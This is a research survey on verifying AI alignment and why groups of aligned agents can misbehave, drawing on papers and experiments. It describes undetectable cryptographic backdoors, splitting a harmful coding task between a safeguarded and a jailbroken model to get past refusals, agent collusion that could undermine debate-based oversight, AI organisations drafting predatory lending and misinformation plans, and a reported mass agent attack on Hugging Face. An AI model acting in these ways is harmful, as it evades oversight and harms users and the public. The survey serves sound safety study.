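A verification method can combine any two of three properties: soundness (it approves no misaligned system), completeness (it approves every aligned one) and speed. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponentially long. Faster methods can soundly certify a network, but only for a limited range of inputs. Ordinary testing is quick and may approve every aligned system, but it can also approve a misaligned one. Agarwal places training by human feedback and most current safety evaluations in this last group, and asks developers to state which property their evidence lacks.

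Part of the argument is that a limited number of tests can force a sound tester, one that never accepts a misaligned system, to reject some aligned systems too. Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" to at least 95% of possible inputs. It answers "yes" whenever the input is above a threshold θ, so it is aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A tester who tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets nine "yes" answers whether θ is 0.04 or 0.06. A sound tester must therefore reject both systems, although the first is aligned. Agarwal proves that, with *n* tests, some choice of standard (here, 95%) forces a tester to reject aligned systems across an interval of width at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)).

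But a tester who knows the standard in advance would try 0.05, where the two systems give different answers. Someone who can read θ doesn't need to test anything. Agarwal claims that this barrier would remain even if NP-complete problems were easy, but that is true only for testers who can't look inside the system. Developers have their models' weights, so the barrier isn't absolute for them.

Reading the weights doesn't always help, though. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) uses cryptography to construct systems with a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. For any efficient alignment method that preserves a system's abilities, somebody could build a system whose backdoor survives the method and is practically impossible to find. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a backdoor, so this worst case matters more when a malicious developer, or a capable AI system helping to build its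 successor, might plant one.

Agarwal's experiment shows a more ordinary difficulty with a network of two inputs and 32 units, which was supposed to output at least 0.5 for every input in a certain square. The checking method, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. It certified the network on 49% of the square but couldn't certify it on 64% or more. Such methods can produce bounds that are too wide because they ignore connections between units. If two units always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method can only place it between −1 and 1.

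Agarwal presents the failure as confirmation of the theorem, but a better method could settle this case. With two inputs, 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 regions, and a computer can check each one exactly almost instantly. The network also reached only 95% accuracy, so it may really have violated the requirement in part of the square. Exact checking quickly becomes impractical as networks grow, so often only cautious methods remain.

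### Systems built to be checked

As Großmann acknowledges, worst-case results don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. Engineers usually choose a design they can reason about, rather than writing an arbitrary program and then asking whether it is safe. A programmer who uses only loops with a fixed number of repetitions knows that the program will stop, even though Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. A developer can also require a system to supply a formal proof along with its plan, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

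The most developed proposal of this kind is Guaranteed Safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, for example that the probability of a certain harm stays below one in a million.

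In the delivery robot example, the world model is the list of 150 states and the rule for how each move changes them. The specification is that the vase must stay whole. The verifier follows the robot's policy from the starting square until the robot either finishes or repeats a state, which takes at most 150 steps. If the vase never breaks, the policy is safe in that model, even if the system that found the policy was too complicated to understand.

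Now suppose the owner has a cat that jumps onto the table whenever the robot passes. The proof is still correct, but the vase breaks because the model contains no cat. The proof would also hold if the robot knocked over a lamp, because the specification mentions only the vase. The approach therefore moves much of the difficulty from checking the agent to describing the world and saying what counts as harm. A designer can include more possible events in the model, but then the verifier will approve fewer useful actions.

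Some facts are missing from the model because they don't exist yet when people write it. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. As far as anyone knows at the time, the work is harmless. Later a new pathogen appears that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same ability becomes dangerous. No verifier could have found this danger by examining the system more carefully.

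Guarantees of this kind are most plausible where people already have good models, as they do for some machines and much ordinary software. The specification can also cover much less than all human values. For example, a proof that a system can't send data outside a building requires a model of its network connections, but not a theory of what is good. For an assistant that advises millions of people, the model would have to include how those people will react, and nobody can model that accurately enough for a proof.

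## Why can a group of aligned agents still behave badly?

A proof that one system is safe covers only that system. In practice, assistants, trading programs and vehicles working for different people interact, and the group can do badly even if each one does its job faithfully. This can happen when the agents serve people with different interests, and even when they all have exactly the same goal.

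### Ten faithful agents

Suppose ten people each have an agent that manages their money. Each agent may pay 1 into a common project. Every payment creates 3, which the ten people share equally, so a payment brings the payer's own principal 0.3 and costs 1. The agent loses 0.7 by paying, whatever the others do:

| Other agents that pay | Result if this agent pays | Result if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
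| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

An agent that wants only the best for its principal therefore never pays. All ten people end up with 0, though each would have gained 2 if every agent had paid. This is a social dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for nobody to pay. More intelligent agents would not escape it, because each is already making the best choice for its principal.

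The dilemma appears only when the group is large enough. If two people share the 3, a payer gets back 1.5, so faithful agents pay, and a developer who tested them in pairs would see perfect cooperation. With four or more people, a payer gets back less than they put in. With a hundred, a payer loses 0.97, although each person would still gain 2 if everyone paid.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user well, but if every assistant does it, hardly anyone can find a table.

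Agents that meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation. Suppose each agent pays as long as everyone has paid so far, and stops for good after any failure. An agent that keeps its money gains 0.7 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so paying is worthwhile if its discount factor is above about 0.26. But never paying is also an equilibrium, and a single accidental missed payment ends cooperation for good. If each agent misses a payment by accident 1% of the time, ten agents get through a round without an accident 90% of the time, and a hundred agents only 37% of the time. More forgiving rules withstand accidents better but give agents more room to cheat.

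Many AI agents may also run on the same model. As Hammond and colleagues explain, such an agent might reason that its copies will probably decide as it does, so its own payment is evidence that they will pay too. In the example, this is enough reason to pay if an agent's payment raises the chance that each other agent pays by more than 26 percentage points. Philosophers dispute whether an agent should count such evidence when its choice doesn't cause the other agents' choices.

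### How much can perfect service lose?

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study games in which each principal leaves all decisions to one agent. They define four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- Individual capability is how well an agent responds to what the others do.
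- Collective alignment is how similar the agents' preferences are to each other.
- Collective capability (*CC*) is how much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome the agents manage to close.

Agents that are each perfectly aligned and capable can still provably lose almost everything as a group. Suppose two agents each get 100 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and the agent exploiting it gets 101. Exploiting earns an agent 1 point more whatever the other does, so both exploit and get 0. Each gets 100 points less than if both had cooperated, on a scale from −1 to 101.

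Making the agents' preferences more alike doesn't necessarily help. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can approach 100% even as collective alignment approaches 1. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, two agents each name a whole number from 2 to 100. If the numbers match, both agents receive that number. Otherwise, the agent that named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, so they agree almost completely about which outcomes are good. But if one names 100, the other does better with 99, then the first does better with 98, and so on down to the only equilibrium, in which both receive 2.

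The same paper also works out what would be enough for a good result. Roughly, the principals' average loss is at most

misalignment + *r* × [individual mistakes + (1 − *CC*) × (best outcome − worst equilibrium)] + remainder.

Here *r* converts the agents' scales into the principals' scales, and the remainder disappears if the conversion is the same for everyone. If it isn't, even perfect agents may favour the wrong people, because the same preferences fit many scales, as with the household robot. The formula shows that aligning each agent removes only one source of loss. It is less useful for removing the others, because it defines collective capability by how well the agents end up doing rather than by a skill that developers could train.

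### One goal and several good plans

Giving all the agents the same goal removes the conflict between them, but they still have to settle on a plan. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe only if everyone chooses the same side.

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31. Either specialised model would have driven well among others trained on the same rule. The researchers built the mismatch in, so the result doesn't indicate how common such failures would be.

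*Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues, 2024) traces such failures to the step in which a designer splits the group's specification into separate ones for its members. Every member can meet its own specification while the group fails the original. In one of the paper's grid worlds, two agents have to reach targets on opposite sides of a narrow gap. Each loses a point per step and earns 50 for reaching its target. Agents that have learned alone both take the shortest route, so they can meet at the gap. Neither agent's reward gives it a reason to give way. The paper proposes adjusting the rewards or what the agents can observe.

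If the agents can talk, coordination is often easy. One announces what it will do and the rest fit in, and with a shared goal nobody has a reason to lie. But talking may be too slow or too costly, or it may reveal private data. Planning for a shared goal then becomes extremely hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, an early version of a 2002 journal article:

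| Who acts | What each agent sees | Finding the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The whole state | P-complete |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Its own part of the state | NEXP-complete |

NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some of these problems provably cannot be solved in polynomial time.

A single agent can summarise everything it has seen as a set of probabilities for the possible states. With two agents, each must also consider what the other may have seen and how it would react. Suppose two agents act for five steps, and at each step each sees one of two signals and picks one of two actions. Each agent's plan must choose an action for each of 62 possible histories, so there are 2¹²⁴ joint plans, about 2 × 10³⁷. A sixth step raises the number to about 7 × 10⁷⁵.

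The proof uses a tiling puzzle on a floor with about a million squares on each side. Coin flips select two squares, each agent learns the position of one, and each names a tile for its square. They lose a point if the two tiles couldn't belong to the same correctly matched floor. Neither knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of never losing a point only if both follow the same plan for the whole floor, which has about a trillion squares. The coin flips take 80 steps, so a game with a short description can require an enormous plan.

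These are worst-case results about the best possible plan, and real teams usually need only a good one. Free and complete communication also turns the group into a single agent for planning purposes.

### Cooperation can also be the problem

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups into three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else.
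- Collusion: agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

The ten agents that keep their money are in conflict in this sense, though none of them is hostile. The report's example of collusion is the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. The algorithms raised margins by 28% where two stations competed. Such algorithms may serve their owners very well, but customers pay more.

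Training agents to be more cooperative therefore does not solve the problem in every case. The reasoning that could lead ten copies of a model to pay for a common project could also lead two copies to keep prices high. It could undermine scalable oversight methods such as debate too, since debate works only if the critic doesn't side with the system it is supposed to criticise.

The three kinds of failure also scale differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and predicting each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because in both cases the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, and more capable agents pursue their goals more effectively.

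### Does alignment compose?

Großmann argues that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned agents is not necessarily aligned. Showing that a model is aligned justifies releasing it only if it stays aligned when it interacts with other aligned systems. If researchers need a separate notion of group alignment, the guarantee for individual models does not carry over to groups. Alignment must then be established again for each group, and again when groups interact with people and institutions.

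Whether a group of aligned agents can behave badly depends on the definition of "aligned". Hammond and colleagues call an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal. Under that definition, such a group can behave badly, and the ten faithful agents prove it, since one example is enough. They are better evidence than the experiments Großmann cites because, as Großmann acknowledges, none of those experiments established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

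Other writers call an agent aligned only if it also does what is good for others. An agent that gave everyone's gains equal weight would give up 1 to create 3, whatever the others did. Such agents have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. Suppose each of the thousand delivery robots whose crossings together kill a lawn cares about the grass as much as the lawn's owners do. If a robot expects the others to cross, it can't save the grass by going round, so it may as well take the short cut. All of them crossing is therefore an equilibrium, even though every robot would prefer that they all went round.

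Großmann objects to judging alignment by consequences because the verdict could change years later. An AI system that invented the transformer in 2000 might have looked aligned at the time, but would become misaligned in retrospect if transformers eventually did severe harm. This is a good objection to using hindsight, but the thicker definition doesn't require hindsight, since an agent can take account of the effects on others that it can foresee.

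We could also call an agent aligned only if it always helps bring about a good result for the group. A group of aligned agents would then behave well by definition. But we couldn't tell whether an agent was aligned by examining it alone, because a program that drives on the left would be aligned in Delhi and misaligned in Chicago.

Some narrower properties do carry over from individual agents to the group. If vases break only when a robot hits them, and no robot hits a vase, the group breaks no vases. This reasoning works whenever every failure of the group includes a failure by some member. It fails when agents can divide a harmful task into parts. Hammond and colleagues describe a test in which an adversary combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model with strict safeguards, with a weaker model whose safeguards had been bypassed. Each model alone produced the requested insecure code less than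 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The capable model did the difficult parts, which looked harmless, and the weaker one did the rest.

The defensible claim is that aligned agents do not "by default" form an aligned group, but might if the group's structure preserves the constraints that matter, as *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) argues. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further and argues that a suitable structure can produce reliable behaviour from unreliable members, as human institutions are meant to do.

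### Changing the world around the agents

In *A Playground for the Value Alignment Problem*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega (2019) distinguish building values into agents from building them into the social system that governs the agents. Their main example is water policy, where higher tariffs for large consumers, or meters that block abnormally high use, can protect the supply even if no household cares about it.

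Researchers on normative multi-agent systems, including Carles Sierra and colleagues, therefore study whether rules are aligned with values. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023), for example, describes a world by its states, its actions and the transitions between states. A norm is a rule about when an agent may take an action and what follows if it does, so adding a norm changes the transitions. The norm is aligned with a value to the extent that paths through the changed world lead to states that rank higher under that value.

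In the ten-agent project, a norm requiring everyone to pay raises each person's payoff from 0 to 2, so it is well aligned with the value of prosperity. If each payment created only 0.5, the same norm would leave everyone 0.5 worse off. Alignment in this sense depends on the world in which the norm applies, and someone still has to decide how each value ranks the states. The definition also assumes that the norm changes what happens, but an agent that chooses for itself needs a reason to comply.

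Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Multi-Agent Environments* (2023), calculate how large that reason must be. Their method, called ethical embedding, gives each agent the reward

*R*₀ + *w* × *R*ₑ,

where *R*₀ is the reward for the agent's own task, *R*ₑ rewards praiseworthy actions and penalises blameworthy ones, and *w* is the ethical weight. The aim is to find the smallest *w* that makes ethical conduct optimal. If *R*ₑ is 1 for paying into the common project, paying changes an agent's total reward by *w* − 0.7, so the weight must exceed 0.7. At 0.8, every agent pays whatever the others do.

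A much larger weight, such as 5, would also work here, but the agents would then keep paying even if the project produced nothing. Large weights can also make training unstable, and they cost more if the extra reward is real money.

### Five agents and a donation box

The exact method is guaranteed to work only in games where every agent sees the whole environment and has a best behaviour that doesn't depend on what the others do. It also needs a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best response. Such algorithms become impractical in large environments, and the original test had two agents on a 3 × 4 map.

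Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, moved to five agents on a 16 × 32 map. Two agents on the small map can be positioned in 144 ways, while five agents on the large one can be positioned in up to 35 trillion, even without counting apples. The researchers therefore replaced exact equilibria with whatever policies a deep reinforcement learning algorithm found.

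In the game, agents gather apples and need 15 to survive. Two of the five agents always succeed in picking up an apple, while the other three often fail. Each agent sees only a 9 × 9 area. An agent with enough apples can put spare ones in a donation box, losing 1 point and earning an ethical reward of 0.7 multiplied by *w*. An agent that takes apples from the box without needing them gets an ethical penalty of 1, also multiplied by *w*.

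The search for the weight went as follows:

1. The researchers trained the agents with a weight of 10, high enough to put ethics first. The result served as the reference.
2. They trained the agents again with a weight of 0, which produced purely selfish behaviour.
3. For each agent, they calculated the weight at which both policies would score the same. For one of the good gatherers, the reference earned −164.65 + 15.33*w* and the selfish policy −125.33 − 0.28*w*, which are equal at a weight of about 2.5.
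4. They took the highest such weight, added a little to reach 2.6, trained the agents once more, and checked that they behaved as ethically as the reference.

The five agents never all survived without an ethical reward. When that reward had a weight of 2.6, they all survived in every simulation, and no agent acted unethically in 1,000 simulations. The two good gatherers did somewhat worse for themselves than under the selfish policy.

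A related paper by the same group, *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found the weight by repeatedly halving the range between 0 and 10. It raised the survival threshold to 40 apples and tested two populations:

| Good gatherers | Ethical weight | All survive without ethical reward | All survive with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

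Each population required seven training runs, one for the reference and six for the search. The final agents learned these policies with a different algorithm from the one used in the search, which is some evidence that the incentive doesn't depend on a particular learner. But the check for ethical behaviour adds up the agents' ethical scores, so one agent's gain can hide another's loss. In the second population, the only poor gatherer scored −18.1 on its own task, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy.

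### What the larger experiments leave unproved

The guarantee does not hold without exact equilibria. The agents behaved well in the simulations, but no theorem rules out a better selfish strategy that the learning algorithm failed to find.

Even the formal definition of success in these papers is weaker than it may sound, because it requires only that at least one equilibrium of the redesigned game be ethical. Suppose the common project gives each agent 3 if all ten agents pay and nothing otherwise. Everyone paying is then already an equilibrium with a weight of 0, since any agent that didn't pay would end up 2 worse off. But nobody paying is also an equilibrium, and removing it takes a weight above 1. A training run that settled on everyone paying would not reveal that the bad equilibrium was still there.

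The experiments also cover only one value, beneficence, with a hand-written reward that counts donations rather than lives saved. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, presents an exact method for several ranked values and demonstrates it on one autonomous vehicle. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues leave the case of multiple values in groups of agents to future work.

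Finally, the designer of the apple game sets every agent's reward. Hammond and colleagues point out that changing agents' objectives is unlikely to help when independent, self-interested developers build them. Outside a simulation, the ethical reward would have to be something like a payment or a fine, and somebody would have to detect violations. If an inspector catches one in ten of the agents that keep their money, the fine has to exceed 7 to outweigh the 0.7 each one saves.

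## What have experiments with groups of AI agents found?

Companies already put language models to work in teams, and the example of the ten agents that keep their money doesn't show whether these models' good behaviour carries over to groups. To test this, researchers can give a model a task to do alone, give the same task to a team of copies of that model, and compare the results. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this, mainly with Anthropic's Claude models, in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

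### One consultant and a whole firm

The study defines an AI organisation as a team of agents that have different roles, communicate, and work towards a common goal. Each of its 12 tasks sets a business goal against an ethical one.

In ten of the tasks, the agents work as consultants and write a proposal for a client. Each task draws on conduct that a US federal agency has penalised. In one, a bank wants to earn 25% more from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority communities that pay late fees and keep refinancing. (Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle a lending-discrimination case.) The organisation has managers, specialists and interns that email each other, and one agent writes the final proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and must simulate a discussion among them before answering, which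 makes role-playing a less likely explanation for any difference between the organisation and the single agent.

The other two tasks go to a software team, in which a project manager divides the work and coding agents approve each other's code. One is to build a system that recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false articles tend to get more views, with the goal of attracting as many views as possible. The other is to write a policy for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

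Every solution receives a business score and an ethics score, each from 0 to 1. For proposals, a panel of seven language models gives both scores. The panel scores business with a rubric from consulting competitions, and ethics with a rubric adapted from Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. "Aligned" here means following that constitution. The researchers score software without judges, by running it and counting views and false articles, or costs and missed cases of sepsis.

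On average, organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher on business and lower on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent. In a summary of the study, Shen and colleagues report that on the bank's request, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 and 0.35. The single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed fairer loans and financial education. The organisation proposed finding customers in low-income areas, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and preparing documents to defend the plan to regulators.

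Part of the gap arises because single agents refuse more often, and a refusal usually gets a near-maximum ethics score. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the original scale of 1 to 7. With refusals excluded, they still scored 2.27 points higher, so refusals account for only about 22% of the gap.

Human raters found the same difference when they judged 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them. They were told to consider what would happen if a company carried out the plan, and to ignore any cautious wording. They gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the model judges. Each proposal had only one rater, who was not an expert in ethics, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

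Ethical answers lose business points partly by design, because the business rubric takes marks off a proposal that turns to a "more generic or ethical problem". The researchers also built the software tasks so that no solution could fully meet both the business and ethical goals. The study therefore shows how organisations choose when profit and ethics conflict, but not how often they would face that conflict.

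### How the ethical constraint got lost

The agents' transcripts suggest two explanations. One is that dividing a task gives each agent a narrow job, and the agent tends to overlook any constraint not written into that job. Consultants with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to web searches or financial projections simply did the work. A single agent handling the whole problem always considered the ethics.

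One run of the news task shows how far this can go. An agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation. Another wrote the code that ranked the articles by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

The system gave a score of 1 to articles it was certain were false and 0.3 to articles it was certain were true, so 88% of the articles it recommended were false. In a single agent's system, the figure was 20%, which also exceeded the task's 5% limit. The same formula would make sense for sending suspicious articles to fact-checkers, so this may have been a mix-up between agents rather than a decision to spread falsehoods.

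The other explanation is that concerns failed to spread. Some consultants ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Agents that refused to take part also dropped out of the correspondence, which left the final proposal to those that were willing. Other agents added caveats to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy.

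Reading transcripts can suggest causes but can't establish them, and Shen and colleagues leave remedies such as monitoring agents to future work. Their results on structure seem to fit the first explanation better. In a sample of 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, the links between agents made little difference. If concerns had merely failed to reach other agents, better links should have helped. In the software tasks, a single agent scored 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight all scored about 0.75 to 0.85, so most of the drop came when the work was first divided.

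### Does a better-aligned model close the gap?

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. The table gives the organisation's score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
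| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

In the consultancy and sepsis tasks, the ethics gap almost closed, but the organisations also lost nearly all of their business advantage. In the news task, the gap stayed the same because single agents and organisations both gained 0.213 on ethics with Opus 4.5. An organisation of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent.

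Improving the individual model did improve the group, but the results suggest that testing models individually is not enough to predict how a group will behave. In the consultancy tasks, the newer model's ethics score was only 0.066 higher than the older one's when each worked alone, but its organisations scored 0.504 higher, about half the scale. Despite the higher average, some Opus 4.5 organisations still wrote proposals with very low ethics scores in two scenarios, one about a car plant and the other about an election campaign.

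The two models differ in more than their alignment training, so we can't tell from the comparison what closed the gap. The gap is also not universal. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a large one, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so its organisations had little room to score lower. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format. When judges used a rubric based on OpenAI's published specification, a gap appeared in only some scenarios, including the bank's. It is unclear whether OpenAI trained these models to follow that specification.

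### How far one agent's values spread

In these organisations, good influences often stopped at one agent. Liu, Liu and Shen (*ValueFlow*, 2026) measured how far a deliberate change in some agents' values spreads. They took 56 values from a psychological survey, such as self-discipline and true friendship, and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about each. A model judge scored the answers from 0 to 10 by how strongly they endorsed the value.

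In the basic test, an agent reads the answers of five others before giving its own, and the researchers push some of those five towards an extreme. If *x* is the average score of the answers it reads, its own score *y* roughly follows a straight line:

*y* = *bx* + *c*.

The slope *b* is the agent's susceptibility. With *b* = 0.6, raising the average by 5 points raises the agent's score by 3. Averaged over all the values, *b* ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to about 0.6 for Gemma 3 27B. *b* also varied by value. In Qwen3-8B, true friendship and self-discipline were hard to shift, while concern for one's public image was easy to shift.

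For a whole network, the measure is the share of the injected change that reaches the final answers:

system susceptibility = average change in the final scores / change at the source.

The researchers built a layered network with five agents per layer, in which every agent reads the whole layer before it, and changed the first layer. If each layer passed on a fraction *b* of the change, then after five layers 90% would remain for a value with *b* = 0.98, 7% with *b* = 0.59, and 0.2% with *b* = 0.28. In the measurements, the change likewise persisted for the most susceptible value and faded within the early layers for the least susceptible. In other networks, a change at a central agent spread further than one at the edge, and an agent that also read many unaffected answers diluted it. A fault is therefore particularly risky in a coordinator that every agent reads.

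Answering survey questions is quite different from real work, so the researchers also tested a chain of three agents that plan, draft and revise a text. They gave the planner an instruction that favoured a particular value. For both values tested, the effect carried through to the finished text almost undiminished. This is not very surprising, because the drafter is supposed to follow the plan.

*ValueFlow* measures drift without treating any value as the right one. The susceptibility that lets a bad value spread would also let good agents correct a bad one. High susceptibility is a problem only if the bad influences are more numerous or better placed than the good ones.

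### Stuck with the majority

Influence travels one way through those networks, but when agents keep responding to each other, a shift in opinion can sustain itself. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied this with nine models and 100 pairs of opposed opinions. Each agent in a group supports A or B. At every step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it the opinions of all the others, and asks it to choose which opinion to support. The agent has no memory, even of its own previous opinion.

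Let *m* be the share of agents that support A minus the share that support B. For almost all models and pairs, the probability that an agent chooses A fits one formula:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))].

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The majority force β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is their own bias towards A. The same formula describes atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with each other and with an outside magnetic field.

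With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, values chosen for illustration, an agent in an evenly divided group picks A 60% of the time, so the group drifts towards A. But if 95% of the others support B, the agent picks A only 4% of the time. A group that starts with this much support for B stays at about 96% support, even though none of its agents leans towards B.

A group can get stuck like this only if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

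√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit rises quickly with the majority force:

| Majority force β | Largest bias that can leave a group stuck | How often an agent with that bias picks A in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

By this test, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. Simulations that started with 95% of the agents on the wrong side matched the prediction well.

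A temporary minority can also push a group into such a state. In the example with β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, the theory predicts that about 15 agents that always support B would switch a group of 50 from A to B, and that the group would stay with B after they left. In one experiment, 35 agents with a fixed opinion permanently changed the opinion of 50 Gemma agents about whether gender should follow self-identification or biological sex. When the topic was renewable energy, even 225 fixed-opinion agents had no lasting effect.

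De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it settles on the opposite of the opinion it reaches from an even split. This is very different from violating a constitution. One of the opinion pairs is cats against dogs, so a group that settled on the less favoured pet would count as misaligned. Großmann, who cites this study alongside the one on AI organisations, also notes that the two studies use different notions of alignment. The experiment does show that a group can abandon its members' usual position, whether or not that position is a good one.

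The set-up also leaves agents little to go on except the majority, since they hear no arguments and most of the questions have no correct answer. Conformity can be much weaker when a question has a correct answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models able to solve its tasks reliably conformed only 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people facing a unanimous group in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment. But each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest, which are also likely to be the ones where people most need an independent second opinion.

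Larger groups may not be safer. De Marzo's earlier work found that models stop reaching a consensus above a certain group size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to the difficulty of spotting a slight majority in a long list. When three-quarters of a group agreed, models recognised the majority at every size tested. If a clear majority holds a wrong opinion, a large group could therefore stay stuck on it as easily as a small one.

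Peer influence also appeared outside such simulations. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that in July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately joined in the attack on Hugging Face, and some cited what their peers were doing.

### Who speaks first

Early opinions can carry extra weight even if every agent speaks only once. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents assess 5,760 invented loan applications. A consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager spoke in turn, each reading what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. The researchers changed only the order:

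| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% |

For the larger Llama model, the order in which the agents spoke changed the outcome for at least 1,250 applicants. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. In the large models, the agents agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and later agents almost never corrected an error, so the first speaker effectively decided the outcome.

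The paper concludes that larger models make such effects stronger. Its figures on agreement support this, but the effect of order on approvals shrank from 59 points to about 21. High agreement is also ambiguous, because four copies of a capable model might reach the same verdict independently. The paper's full title adds that safety does not depend on alignment, but the experiment didn't test this, because it never compared more and less aligned models. There was also no correct approval rate to judge the results against, and the four roles had different priorities so that they would sometimes disagree.

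Having the agents answer separately removes the effect of order, but it leaves the problem of combining their answers. When a fifth agent combined them, the small Llama model approved 98.3% of all applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The large model did better, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Independent opinions are useful only if the agent combining them can weigh them, which is a known difficulty in scalable oversight.

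### What newer models change

The models in these studies are several generations old. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers newer ones, up to Claude Mythos 5, and finds that greater ability fixes some group failures but not others.

One test isolates the problem of an agent's concerns not spreading to the rest of its group. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents show which is right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A group can therefore ignore a lone member's objection even when, as in this test, its members' values don't conflict.

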